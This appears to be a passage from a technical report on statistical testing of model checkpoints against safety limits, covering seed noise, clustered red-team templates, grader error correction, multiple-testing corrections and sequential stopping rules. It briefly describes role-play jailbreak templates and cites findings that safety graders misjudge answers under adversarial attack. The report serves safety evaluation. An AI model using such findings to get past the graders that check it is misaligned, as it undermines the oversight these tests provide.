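When a developer chooses between fixed sets of weights, the seed's effect is part of what the tests should measure. If a lucky seed made F safer, F will still be safer after release, and only question, response and grader noise obscure its true failure rate. The seed becomes an important source of noise when the choice is between training recipes, such as two data mixes for a future model, because each run is one draw from the results the recipe could give. *Projected Distillation* (2026) makes the same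 distinction and judges claims about a method against the spread between training seeds. With *S* runs, seed noise adds σ²/*S* to the variance of a recipe's average score (σ is now the standard deviation between seeds), however many questions each run answers. If σ is 4.4 points and the developer trains four seeds of each data mix, the difference between the two mixes has a standard error of at least 3.1 points.

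Scores also drift within a run. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) found that the last 30 checkpoints of a one-billion-parameter model spanned 1.7 points on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions. To compare this drift with seed noise, they trained ten such models with different starting weights and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks whose scores varied more across the final checkpoints also tended to vary more with starting weights (R² = 0.82) and data order (R² = 0.86). A developer that can afford only one run can therefore use that run's last few checkpoints to find out which tests are likely to be sensitive to the seed, although the evidence comes from small models and capability benchmarks.

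Averaging scores over neighbouring checkpoints reduces the drift. When Heineman and colleagues used small models to predict which of two large models would score higher, averaging raised the share of correct predictions on their 30-task average from 68.9% to 71.3%. Wang used 500 software tasks to compare two runs that started from the same checkpoint. Averaging each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised the difference between the runs from 1.7 standard errors to 3.5. But because such an average describes the run rather than a single checkpoint, the developer still needs results from the exact weights it will release. Even brief further training produces new weights that those results don't cover.

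### Requests that share a template

Red-teamers, the people who attack a model to find its weaknesses, often write one attack template, such as a role-play story, and insert many different harmful requests. Like rewordings of a single request, these variants are not independent tests. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) sets out the standard adjustment, which comes from survey statistics. The intraclass correlation ρ is the share of the total variance that lies between clusters, here templates. With *n* tests in clusters of *m*, the effective sample size is

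*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ).

Suppose the developer's 200 harmful requests come from 20 templates with ten requests each, and ρ is 0.3. The denominator, called the design effect, is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the 200 requests provide as much information as 54 independent ones. The standard error for F rises from 1.2 to 2.3 percentage points, but a developer using the ordinary formula would still calculate 1.2.

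The result depends heavily on ρ. A correlation of 0.1 would leave 105 effective requests out of 200. Measured values vary widely. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) estimates the correlation for software tasks from the same code repository and for school maths problems from the same template. *Who Gets Named* (2026) reports it for 120 prompts that four models answered five times each, and *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) reports it for industrial maintenance questions that share an underlying rule. The last column of the table applies each correlation to 200 tests in clusters of ten.

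| Source | What the items share | ρ | Effective size of 200 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu, software tasks | Repository | 0.034 | 153 |
| *Who Gets Named* | Prompt | 0.26 | 60 |
| Qiu, maths problems | Template | 0.74 | 26 |
| *DiagnosticIQ* | Maintenance rule | 0.90 | 22 |

None of these tests measures harmful compliance. Attack templates may be more like the maths problems than the software tasks, because a template tends to either get past a model's refusals or fail.

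Qiu also shows that ignoring the clusters makes scores look more precise than they are. Scores on 100 maths problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, but 9.2 points when the problems came from only ten templates. The usual 95% intervals for the ten-template test contained the true score just 51% of the time. Resampling whole templates from the same data, a common remedy, raised this only to 85%, because ten templates are too few to show how much templates differ. Intervals based on a correlation estimated from other questions contained the true score at least 93% of the time.

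Repeated answers to one request also form a cluster, and ρ is then the question variance divided by the total variance. In the earlier example ρ is 0.48, so five answers to each of 200 requests give about as much information as 340 independent tests. The turns of one conversation form a cluster too, since each reply depends on what came before. The simplest approach is to count the conversation as a single test that fails if any turn fails.

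Clustering is less of a problem when two candidates answer the same items. *Who Gets Named* notes that shared prompts make comparisons between models more precise, so widening the interval by the design effect would be a mistake. But if one candidate is weak against a particular template, the differences between the candidates also cluster. In *DiagnosticIQ*, a comparison that treated every question as independent gave a p-value about three times too small. The developer can avoid this error by averaging the difference within each template and treating the templates as the sample.

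### When the grader is wrong

Two numbers describe a grader's reliability. Sensitivity is the share of real failures that it flags, and specificity is the share of acceptable answers that it passes. For a true failure rate *p*, the flagged rate *r* is on average

*r* = *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity).

If the true failure rate is 1% and the grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 97%, then 100 out of 10,000 answers are real failures, and the grader flags 90 of them. It also flags 297 (3%) of the 9,900 acceptable answers. The recorded failure rate is 3.87%, almost four times the true one, and 77% of the flags are false alarms.

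This grader is realistic. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 had a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 97% when judging whether two reviewers' comments on a scientific paper were similar. Safety graders can be much worse. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared four with human labels on 596 answers. A classifier built for the purpose caught 97% of the harmful answers but also flagged about 16% of the harmless ones, so a model that never failed would appear to fail about 16% of the time. Three general-purpose models missed between 35% and 94% of the harmful answers. The worst would record a failure rate of about 6% for a model that complied with every harmful request.

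If the developer knows the sensitivity and specificity, it can solve the equation for the true rate:

estimated *p* = (*r* + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

In the example this gives (0.0387 − 0.03)/0.87, or 1%. Rogan and Gladen published the correction in 1978, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language-model graders. In practice the developer has to estimate the grader's error rates from a calibration set, a collection of answers that people have labelled. If the set contains *m*₀ acceptable answers and *m*₁ failures, and the grader alone has marked *n* further answers, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

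[*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + (1 − *p*)² × spec(1 − spec)/*m*₀ + *p*² × sens(1 − sens)/*m*₁] / (sens + spec − 1)².

When failures are rare, the middle term dominates. With 10,000 graded answers and a calibration set of 300 acceptable answers and 50 failures, the standard error is 1.1 percentage points, which is more than the failure rate. Grading a million more answers would hardly reduce it, because the developer still wouldn't know whether the specificity is 97% or 98%. If people labelled 350 randomly chosen answers from the candidate instead, the standard error would be about half as large.

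*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) turns the correction into a test of a safety limit. The test converts the limit into the rate at which the grader would flag a candidate exactly at the limit, then subtracts a margin for the uncertainty in both sets of answers. With the grader above, a 5% limit becomes a flagged rate of 7.35%. For the sample sizes above and a 5% chance of wrongly passing a candidate at the limit, the margin lowers the cutoff to 5.7%. The grader would flag 5.6% of F's answers on average, given F's true rate of 3%, so F would pass only about half the time. If the developer knew the grader's error rates exactly, the cutoff would be 6.9% and F would almost always pass.

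Feng and colleagues also derive when using a grader gives a more powerful test than using the human labels alone. For F and a 5% limit, a grader with 90% sensitivity does so only if its specificity is above about 98.4%. Their guarantee against passing bad candidates is approximate, and they warn that it may lose accuracy when failures are rare or the calibration set is very small.

For rare failures, having people check every answer the grader flags is usually better. In the example, they would read 387 answers and find 90 real failures, a confirmed rate of 0.9%. The developer would then divide that rate by the grader's sensitivity. If the sensitivity is estimated from 50 known failures, the resulting failure rate has a standard error of about 0.12 points, roughly a tenth of the earlier figure for a similar amount of human labelling. This only works if the known failures resemble the ones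 the candidate produces, since the grader could miss a new kind of failure.

Repeated ratings from the same LLM grader are a poor substitute for human labels. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings of one item by the same model were equivalent to between 1.1 and 1.8 independent ratings, because the model tends to repeat its mistakes.

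The corrections also assume that the grader's error rates are the same on the calibration set and the candidate's answers. Lee and colleagues show that their correction still works when the two sets contain different shares of failures, so a developer can deliberately add extra failures to the calibration set. The correction doesn't work if the error rates differ between the sets. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of 6,442 answers with human-verified labels, found that graders did only slightly better than chance on average under adversarial attack, partly because attacks can produce garbled answers unlike those the graders learned from. In *MARO* (2026), Khoeurn, Oh and colleagues changed some grades on identical answers just by removing a record of automated checks from the grader's input. The developer should use the same grader and the same inputs for every candidate, and calibrate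 on answers from the attacks it will run. It should also check the error rates separately for a few candidates, because a later checkpoint may refuse in a style that the grader misreads.

### The pilot

A pilot is a small trial in which the developer measures these quantities before spending the main budget. In the eight-checkpoint example, the developer might give B, E and G the same 240 harmful requests, four from each of 60 templates, and collect two answers per request from each checkpoint. At the earlier price of 4.4 cents an answer, the 1,440 answers would cost about $63 plus grading. People would label all the flagged answers and a random sample of the rest.

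| What to estimate | How | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Response variance | Half the share of requests whose two answers differ in outcome | New requests or repeats |
| Correlation within templates | Share of the variance that lies between templates | How many templates to write |
| Correlation between candidates | Results of two candidates on the same requests | Tests needed to rank them |
| Grader's sensitivity and specificity | Human labels | Whether the grader is good enough |
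| Cost and time per test | Bills and logs | How many tests the budget allows |

The developer can then work out the size of the main test. Measuring F's harmful compliance with a standard error of half a point takes about 1,160 independent requests. If the correlation within templates is 0.26 in the pilot and each template supplies ten requests, the same precision takes about 3,900 requests from 390 templates. With only two requests per template, it takes about 1,460 requests but 730 templates. Which plan is cheaper depends on whether running the model or writing new attacks costs more. A pilot needs more than one seed only if the developer is choosing between recipes.

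A checkpoint with a 3% failure rate would fail on only about seven of the pilot's 240 requests, too few to estimate how failures cluster. Qiu cites medical trials, where pilots are also usually too small to estimate clustering well. Results from earlier models can help. On the software tasks, Qiu used the published results of ten other systems to predict how much concentrating the test on a few repositories would widen the spread of scores. With two or more repositories, the prediction was within 3% of the median for 119 further systems, and predictions from three systems were nearly as good as those from ten. A laboratory has such records for its previous models, and it can use helpful-only versions to generate plenty of harmful answers for measuring the grader's sensitivity.

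The developer needs to choose a grader using one set of pilot answers and estimate its error rates using another, because reusing the same answers would make the grader look better than it is. To check whether the pilot's estimates hold up elsewhere, the developer should keep all variants of a template on the same side of the data split. Otherwise, the check would be too easy.

A pilot without failures provides little evidence about safety. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the example of a test of 520 independent prompts that finds no failures. That result reduces the odds that the failure rate is 0.1% rather than 0.05% to only 77% of what they were before.

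The usual interval, the measured rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is also unreliable here because it assumes that the measured rate approximately follows a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against this approximation for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions, and for rare failures even a few hundred are too few. Checkpoint A helps with 0.5% of harmful requests, so it has a 37% chance of no failures in 200 independent tests. The measured rate and its estimated standard error are then both zero, and the interval contains only zero. The nominal 95% interval therefore contains A's true rate only about 63% of the time.

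A common rule of thumb is to use the normal approximation only when the test is expected to produce at least ten failures, which for A would take 2,000 requests. When fewer are expected, the developer should calculate from the binomial distribution, which gives the exact probability of each possible number of failures. If 200 independent tests produce no failures, this calculation gives a 95% upper bound of 1.5% on the true failure rate.

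## Testing each candidate a fixed number of times

Once the developer has chosen its limits and tolerances and run a pilot, it can plan the main test. The simplest plan fixes in advance the number of tests each candidate takes, *n*, and the maximum number of failures allowed, *c*. The developer presumes that each candidate is infeasible and passes it only if a candidate at the limit would rarely fail so few times. The sample sizes below assume independent tests and a reliable grader. If requests share templates, the developer needs more of them.

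### Allowing no failures

The strictest rule accepts a candidate only if it passes every test. A candidate whose true failure rate equals the limit *h* passes all *n* tests with probability (1 − *h*)ⁿ. Candidates above the limit are less likely to pass, so the developer only needs to choose *n* large enough to make (1 − *h*)ⁿ acceptably small. For a 5% limit and a 5% chance of false acceptance, 0.95ⁿ has to be at most 0.05, which takes 59 tests. A 2% limit takes 149 tests for the same chance of false acceptance.

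These are the smallest tests that can certify a candidate at 95% confidence, but they reject many safe ones. A checkpoint that helps with 1% of harmful requests, a fifth of the limit, completes 59 requests without a failure only about 55% of the time. In the eight-checkpoint example, D, with a rate of 1.3%, passes 46% of the time, and F, with a rate of 3%, passes 17% of the time. A developer that sees one failure in 59 requests will also be tempted to rerun the test, and each rerun gives an unsafe checkpoint another chance to pass.

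### Allowing some failures

The chance that a test passes a candidate that deserves to pass is the test's power. To increase it without accepting more unsafe candidates, the developer has to run more tests and allow a few failures. If *X* is the number of failures in *n* tests of a candidate with true rate *p*, the binomial distribution gives

P(*X* ≤ *c*) = Σ C(*n*, *j*) *p*ʲ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over *j* = 0, …, *c*,

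where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to place *j* failures among *n* tests. The developer chooses *n* and *c* to meet two conditions:

- at *p* = *h*, the probability of passing is at most the allowed chance of false acceptance;
- at some lower rate *p*₁, the probability of passing is at least the power the developer wants.

The tolerance determines *p*₁. With the stricter working limit from the second section, the desirable zone ends at D's rate of 1.3%, so the developer can require a test that passes D at least 90% of the time. For each *c* = 0, 1, 2 and so on, the developer finds the smallest *n* that meets the first condition, and stops when the test also meets this 90% requirement.

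| Failures allowed | Requests needed (5% limit) | D (1.3%) passes | F (3%) passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 46% | 17% |
| 1 | 93 | 66% | 23% |
| 2 | 124 | 78% | 28% |
| 3 | 153 | 86% | 32% |
| 4 | 181 | 91% | 37% |

So 181 requests with at most four failures is enough, which is about three times as many requests as the zero-failure test needs. For unauthorised actions, with a 2% limit and a true rate of 0.5% for D, the same search gives 456 agent tasks with at most four failures. At 200 requests, the exact test allows four failures, while the obvious rule from the first section allows ten.

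The developer can also report the result as a p-value, the chance that a candidate exactly at the limit would fail no more often than this one did. For a 5% limit, four failures in 200 requests give a p-value of 2.6%, and five give 6.2%. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection From Tuning to Guarantees* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) recommends this exact calculation over general-purpose bounds for yes-or-no outcomes. The best known of those bounds, Hoeffding's inequality, works for any score between 0 and 1 but doesn't account for the low variance of rare failures. With it, a developer would need 600 tests without a failure to certify a 5% limit, instead of 59.

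### Correcting for several candidates

A 5% chance of false acceptance is reasonable for one candidate, but the chance of falsely accepting at least one can be much higher when there are several. If eight checkpoints are all exactly at the limit and each takes a separate test at the 5% level, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%. The developer would then release an unsafe checkpoint, because all eight are unsafe. The probability is lower if all eight answer the same requests and tend to fail on the same ones, and it is only 5% if their failures coincide completely.

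The Bonferroni correction divides the allowed error by the number of candidates, *k*, and tests each one at the level α/*k*. The chance of at least one false acceptance is never greater than the sum of the separate chances, so it is at most *k* × α/*k* = α. This holds however the candidates' results depend on each other, and the developer can therefore give all of them the same requests. If the results are independent, a product formula due to Šidák allows a slightly higher level:

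1 − (1 − α)^(1/*k*).

For eight candidates and a total error probability of 5%, Bonferroni gives 0.625% each and Šidák 0.639%. With Bonferroni, the zero-failure tests grow from 59 to 99 requests for the 5% limit and from 149 to 252 tasks for the 2% limit. Šidák's formula is hardly worth using here, because it saves only one task for the 2% limit and no requests for the 5% limit, and it assumes independence, which would not hold if candidates shared requests.

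The correction grows slowly with the number of candidates because the size of a zero-failure test depends on the logarithm of the error level. For 120 candidates, the tests need 152 and 386 trials per candidate, about one and a half times as many as for eight. The total number of trials still grows somewhat faster than the number of candidates.

A test that allows failures must also be larger. To pass D at least 90% of the time at the corrected level, the developer needs 331 harmful requests and can allow at most seven failures, compared with 181 requests when testing a single candidate. For unauthorised actions, the developer needs 761 tasks and can allow at most six failures.

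### Passing every safety test

Dividing the 5% by eight, the number of candidates, is enough, because each candidate has to pass both tests. Suppose that a checkpoint breaks the limit on unauthorised actions but is otherwise perfectly safe. Its chance of passing the unauthorised-actions test is at most 0.625%, and adding the harmful-compliance test cannot raise its chance of approval. The same argument applies to any number of safety tests, so the developer can test each limit at the candidate's full level and use the largest p-value as the candidate's p-value. Dividing by sixteen, the number of pass-or-fail decisions, would raise the zero-failure sizes to 113 and 286 for no benefit.

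Medical regulators reason the same way. The US Food and Drug Administration says that a trial needs no statistical adjustment if it must show a benefit on every primary measure.

The rule is stricter than necessary when a candidate breaks several limits at once. If the test results were independent, a checkpoint exactly at both limits would pass both tests only about 0.004% of the time. The developer cannot relax the tests to compensate, because it does not know how many limits the checkpoint breaks.

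Testing only the limit that seems most important is much riskier. Farzaneh and Simeone chose settings for a program that shares radio capacity among phones, with a delay limit for each of two classes of user. When they tested only the first limit, the settings they chose broke the second in 83% of 100 runs, and when they tested only the second, the settings broke the first in 87%.

The chance of a false rejection, by contrast, grows with the number of tests, because a safe candidate has to pass all of them. If it has a 90% chance of passing each test and the results are independent, it has an 81% chance of passing two tests, 59% for five and 35% for ten. A developer who keeps adding safety tests without enlarging them will eventually reject nearly every candidate. To keep the overall chance of false rejection within β, the developer can allow each of *m* tests a chance of β/*m*.

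In the example, D would pass the 331-request test 93% of the time and the 761-task test 91% of the time, but both only 85% of the time. For D to pass both at least 90% of the time, it must pass each about 95% of the time. The smallest such tests use 359 requests and 906 tasks, and each allows up to eight failures. The table compares this design with the zero-failure rule at the same error level and shows how often each checkpoint passes both tests.

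| Checkpoint | No failures in 99 requests and 252 tasks | At most eight failures in 359 requests and in 906 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| A | 37% | over 99% |
| B | 37% | over 99% |
| C | 17% | 99% |
| D | 8% | 91% |
| E | 3% | 64% |
| F | 0.4% | 11% |
| G | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| H | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

The zero-failure rule is nearly useless here. It approves no checkpoint 29% of the time, although six of the eight are feasible, and when it does approve one, it is usually A or B, the least capable. The larger design costs more, mainly because of the agent tasks. At $4 each, its 7,248 agent tasks would cost about $29,000, compared with $8,000 for the zero-failure rule. Its 2,872 harmful requests would cost about $126 before grading.

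Even the larger design nearly always rejects F, which the stricter working limits allow. Passing F 90% of the time on each test would take roughly 1,500 requests and 2,300 tasks per checkpoint. The tasks would cost about $74,000, and F's task success is one percentage point higher than E's.

### Learn then test

The steps so far amount to a general method that Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, developed for setting the adjustable parts of a trained model, such as the confidence at which an image classifier reports an object. The method has three steps:

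1. For each candidate, take as the hypothesis to be refuted that it breaks a limit, and compute a p-value from test data.
2. Apply a correction that keeps the chance of even one false acceptance within α. The candidates that pass form the certified set.
3. Choose any member of the certified set, by any criterion.

With probability at least 1 − α, every candidate in the certified set is safe. The developer can therefore pick the one with the highest task success, the lowest running cost or the best writing style without using more of the error allowance, even if it uses the same test data to choose. If the set is empty, the developer releases nothing.

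The method was designed for settings that can be changed without retraining, and Farzaneh and Simeone discuss only these. *Conformal Calibration* (Simeone, Park and Zecchin, 2025) notes that the statistics apply equally to choices made in training. The method suits saved checkpoints well because they are already trained, so the developer only has to run each one on the tests.

The guarantee covers only the safety of the selected candidate. Farzaneh and Simeone state explicitly that it does not cover whether that candidate is the best. In the example, a developer that could rank the certified checkpoints perfectly would still lose about 1.6 points of task success on average compared with releasing F, because the tests often fail to certify F and sometimes E. Ranking errors would add to the loss. The method also does not limit false rejections, which depend on the power of the developer's tests.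 In the terms of the first section, it allocates the whole total error to false acceptances and none to a wrong choice among the checkpoints that pass.

Farzaneh and Simeone tested the guarantee on 12 versions of a classifier for pictures of clothing, with a 20% limit on the error rate and an allowed 20% chance of exceeding it. Over 100 random splits of the data, the usual practice of taking the version with the lowest measured error picked one that exceeded the limit 53% of the time, compared with 3% for learn then test. Learn then test also picked the version with the lowest measured error, but only from the certified set. A version with a lower measured error also has a lower p-value, so the two picks can differ only when the certified set is empty. The improvement must therefore have come from declining to pick anything when the evidence was weak. A developer that ranks checkpoints by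 capability has more to gain, because the most capable checkpoint may be one of the least safe, in which case the certified set changes which one the developer picks.

The assumptions are modest but easy to violate. The developer has to fix the candidates, the limits, the grader and the number of tests before seeing any results, and can't use the test requests for training or tuning. The tests also have to be independent and drawn from the population of requests that the limit refers to. In *StepCOPS*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) checked how dependence affects a related guarantee for control programs in simulated robots. The guarantee, which had a target of 95%, held 95.7% of the time when they used whole, independent runs as the data, but as little as 83.9% of the time when they cut the runs into consecutive chunks and treated each chunk as independent.

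Holm's procedure can replace Bonferroni in the second step. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with α/*k*, the next with α/(*k* − 1), and so on up to α, stopping at the first one that exceeds its threshold. Like Bonferroni, it works under any dependence, and it certifies every candidate that Bonferroni does and sometimes more. Suppose that A to E have passed both tests in the example. Holm's procedure then tests F at 5%/3, or 1.67%, instead of 0.625%. This allows F nine failures on each test instead of eight and raises its chance of passing both from 11% to 21%. Holm's procedure needs no extra testing, so the developer has no reason to prefer Bonferroni once the results are in.

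Shihab and colleagues measured the gain on language models. They combined six open models with two system prompts and two randomness settings to make 24 candidates. A panel of three AI judges scored the candidates on 11 public benchmarks. For each candidate, they used 4,000 prompts to propose a floor, a score that at least 90% of its answers should reach, and tested the floor on 2,500 new prompts. Over 500 trials, Holm's procedure certified 10.8 candidates on average and Bonferroni certified 7.4. Holm's procedure did not certify any adequate candidate in 2.4% of trials, and Bonferroni did not in 5.6%.

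Their results also show why certification has to come before ranking. The candidate with the highest average score, 82.4 out of 100, ranked 18th of 24 when candidates were compared by the score that 90% of their answers reached. However, the guarantee covers the judges' scores on these benchmarks, and Shihab and colleagues warn against presenting it as a guarantee of safety for people.

### Testing checkpoints in training order

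Checkpoints come in an order, which Bonferroni and Holm don't use. If the developer expects harmful behaviour to increase during a fine-tuning run, it can use fixed-sequence testing. The developer tests A first, then B, and so on, each at the full 5% level, stops at the first checkpoint that fails, and certifies every checkpoint before that one. This method needs no correction for the number of candidates.

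The reason is that the first mistake can only happen at the first infeasible checkpoint in the order, which is G in the example. If G fails its test, the procedure stops and never reaches H. A false acceptance therefore requires G to pass, which has at most a 5% chance of happening. That limit would still hold with a hundred more infeasible checkpoints after G.

Einbinder, Ringel and Romano (2024), in *Semi-Supervised Risk Control via Prediction-Powered Inference*, show that a developer can get the same result without p-values by computing a 95% upper bound on each checkpoint's failure rate, going through the checkpoints in the preset order, and stopping at the first whose bound is not below the limit. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026) applies fixed-sequence testing to language models that reason before they answer, to choose when a model may stop reasoning early. It uses a 5% error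 level and risk limits between 5% and 20%.

With the same 359 requests and 906 tasks, testing at the 5% level instead of 0.625% allows each checkpoint ten failures on each test instead of eight. D then joins the certified set 98% of the time, E 86% and F 29%, compared with 91%, 64% and 11% under Bonferroni. The procedure also requires less testing, because it usually stops early, after about six of the eight checkpoints on average.

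The drawback is that a single failure ends the search. E is feasible but fails about 13% of the time when tested, and the developer then never tests F. The loss is greater when an early checkpoint fails, which can happen if the failure rate does not rise steadily. Suppose that B helps with 6% of harmful requests instead of 0.5%, while the other checkpoints keep their rates. The procedure then stops at B more than 99% of the time and certifies only A, which completes 50% of tasks. The developer never tests D, which completes 62% and is just as safe as before. Even with a rate of 4%, which is within the limit, B would stop the sequence about 85% of the time.

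Angelopoulos et al. and Einbinder et al. prove that the safety guarantee still holds for any preset order, whether or not failure rates rise along it. A poor order makes the developer miss good candidates but does not weaken the guarantee against accepting bad ones.

One remedy is to start at several points, divide the 5% among them, and move forward from each until a checkpoint fails. If the developer starts at A and D with 2.5% each, every checkpoint is allowed up to nine failures on each test, and a bad result for B no longer prevents it from testing D. The table shows how often each checkpoint is certified, assuming independent results.

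| Checkpoint | Bonferroni | In order from A | In order from A, with B at 6% | Starts at A and D, with B at 6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 99% | over 99% | under 1% | under 1% |
| D | 91% | 98% | under 1% | 96% |
| E | 64% | 86% | under 1% | 74% |
| F | 11% | 29% | under 1% | 16% |

Two starting points do better than Bonferroni for the three most capable feasible checkpoints, even with the bad result for B. They do somewhat worse than a single start when failure rates actually rise steadily. Angelopoulos and colleagues also describe a more flexible scheme in which every candidate begins with a share of the error allowance. When a candidate passes, the procedure divides that candidate's share among its neighbours according to weights the developer set in advance.

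The right order for testing checkpoints depends on what the training does. Schreiber and Goldstein found that misalignment mostly appeared late in fine-tuning, which supports starting with the earliest checkpoint when the training data are narrow or risky. Training meant to improve safety suggests starting with the latest. For example, *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) fine-tunes a small Qwen model on 4,409 safety questions and saves it every 69 steps, which gives eleven versions, including the original. A developer who had to certify one of these would naturally start with the last.

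When the developer has no firm expectation, it can learn the order from separate data. Farzaneh and Simeone describe Pareto testing, which uses part of the data to discard every candidate that another one appears to match or beat on all measures, including capability. It sorts the remaining candidates by their p-values on that part, then runs a fixed-sequence test on the rest of the data. The pilot results could be used for the first stage, provided they are not counted again in the second. If the developer instead used the main test results to start with the checkpoint that had the fewest failures, it would again be picking the luckiest of eight, and the 5% guarantee would no longer hold.

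## Stopping the tests early

A fixed-size test gives every checkpoint the same 359 harmful requests, however clear the early results are. Checkpoint H helps with one request in ten, so on average it reaches its ninth failure after 90 requests. The test allows only eight failures, so the developer can stop there and reject H. Stopping early to pass a checkpoint is harder. A developer who stops as soon as the results look good enough may pass a checkpoint because of a lucky stretch, so the error rate calculated for the fixed-size test no longer applies.

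### Why repeated checking raises the error rate

Suppose a checkpoint helps with exactly 5% of harmful requests, which is the limit. The developer calculates the p-value after every request and passes the checkpoint the first time the p-value is 5% or less. From the sample sizes in the last section, the checkpoint passes if it has no failures after 59 requests, at most one after 93, two after 124, three after 153 or four after 181. At each of these points, the chance of few enough failures to pass is just under 5%. But a checkpoint that doesn't pass at one point may pass at a later one, so the chance that it passes somewhere in the first 181 requests is about 12%.

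The risk of rejecting a true hypothesis grows as a tester keeps testing and rechecking the p-value. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, note that a tester who checks continuously is certain to make this error eventually. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, likewise point out that an ordinary confidence interval has its stated coverage only if the tester chose the number of questions beforehand.

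Sequential procedures avoid the problem by requiring stronger evidence each time the developer checks the results, which keeps the overall chance of stopping with the wrong answer within the allowed error. The right procedure for a developer depends mainly on whether its tests return scores or only pass or fail.

### Roughly normal scores

Some safety tests return a score, such as a grader's rating of harm from 0 to 1, averaged over a long conversation. Batur and Kim published a procedure for such scores in 2010, and *Indifference-Zone Relaxation Procedures for Finding Feasible Systems* restates it in full. Call the limit on the average score *q* and the tolerance ε. The developer then proceeds as follows for each candidate and each safety test:

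1. Run *n*₀ first-stage tests and calculate the sample variance *S*² of the scores.
2. Keep a cumulative sum of the amounts by which the scores exceed *q*. Scores below *q* reduce it.
3. After *r* tests, compare the sum with the boundaries ±(*h*²*S*²/(2ε) − ε*r*/2). Declare the candidate infeasible if the sum is at or above the upper boundary, and feasible on this test if it is at or below the lower one. Otherwise, run another test.

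A candidate is out as soon as it fails on one limit, and it passes once it has met them all. The boundaries start far apart and move together at a steady rate, so the region in which testing continues is a triangle. Its size depends on the constant *h*², which has nothing to do with the safety limit *h* in earlier sections. With the setting that Batur and Kim recommend,

η = ½[(2β)^(−2/(*n*₀ − 1)) − 1] and *h*² = 2η(*n*₀ − 1),

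where β is the error allowed for one candidate on one safety test. For *k* independently tested candidates and *s* limits, β = [1 − (1 − α)^(1/*k*)]/*s*. The division by *s* was unnecessary in the last section, where the guarantee covered only false acceptances. It is necessary here because the procedure also limits false rejections, and a safe candidate can be wrongly rejected on any of its tests.

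With eight candidates, two limits, a total error of 5% and 20 first-stage tests, β is 0.32%, η is 0.351 and *h*² is about 13.3. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 and the tolerance is 0.02, the boundaries after *r* tests are ±(13.3 − 0.01*r*). They meet after about 1,334 tests, so no candidate can take more than that, and most take far fewer. The approximation in *Indifference-Zone Relaxation Procedures* gives about 445 tests for a candidate whose true average is one tolerance away from the limit, and about 121 for one that is five tolerances away.

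The first stage should not be too small, because a poor estimate of the variance requires a larger triangle. The cap would be about 1,870 with ten first-stage tests and about 1,120 with 50. Giving all candidates the same test items has little effect by comparison. The candidates are then no longer independent, so β becomes α/(*ks*), but this raises *h*² only from 13.3 to 13.4.

The proof assumes that the scores are normally distributed and the tests are independent. Averages over many answers are approximately normal, but single pass-or-fail results with rare failures are not. In *Finding Feasible Systems in the Presence of a Probability Constraint*, Kim, Andradóttir and colleagues (2024) tried a closely related procedure on a candidate with a 1% failure rate and a limit of 0.83%. The procedure correctly declared the candidate infeasible in only about 10% of trials. This happens because the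 ten first-stage tests of such a candidate contain no failures 90% of the time. The sample variance is then zero, so the triangle has no width and the procedure immediately declares the candidate feasible.

The usual remedy is to group the tests into batches and treat each batch's average as one score. In the same experiments, the procedure reached 95% accuracy only with batches of 300 to 500 tests, depending on the tolerance. With ten batches in the first stage, the developer would have to run 3,000 to 5,000 tests before making any decision. Batches of 32 were enough when the failure rate was 15%. The triangular procedure is therefore a reasonable choice for averaged scores and common failures, but a poor one for most safety limits.

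### A random walk for pass-or-fail tests

Kim and colleagues' 2026 procedure works directly with passes and failures. It pairs each real test result with a simulated one that is a failure with probability *h*, the limit. A running total goes up by one if only the real result is a failure, goes down by one if only the simulated result is a failure, and otherwise stays the same. The developer declares the candidate feasible when the total reaches −*H* and infeasible when it reaches +*H*.

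The total is a random walk, and the classical gambler's ruin result gives the probability that it ends on the wrong side. An upward step has probability *p*(1 − *h*) and a downward step has probability (1 − *p*)*h*. Their ratio is the odds ratio of the real candidate to the limit, which is why the tolerance is an odds ratio θ. For a candidate at the edge of the unacceptable zone, upward steps are θ times as likely as downward ones, and the walk reaches −*H* first with probability 1/(1 + θ^*H*). The developer uses the smallest whole number *H* that makes this probability at most β. The same calculation applies to the opposite mistake.

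In the eight-checkpoint example, β is again 0.32%. For θ = 2, *H* has to be 9, which gives an error of 0.19%, because an *H* of 8 would give 0.39%, which is too high. For θ = 1.5, *H* has to be 15. The procedure needs no first stage, because it doesn't estimate a variance.

Outside the acceptable zone, the average number of tests is close to *H* divided by the distance between the true rate and the limit. With the working limit of 2.56% from the second section and θ = 2, checkpoint D, at 1.3%, takes about 710 requests and checkpoint H, at 10%, takes about 120. A candidate exactly at the working limit takes the most, about 1,620 on average. Kim and colleagues checked their formula for the average by simulation. In one hard case, the formula predicted 1,133 tests and they measured 1,141.

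Unlike the triangle, the walk has no maximum length, so a developer with a fixed budget has to decide beforehand what to do if the money runs out before the test ends. Rejecting the candidate is the safe choice because it can't cause a false acceptance, but the limit on false rejections then no longer holds.

#### Several limits from the same tests

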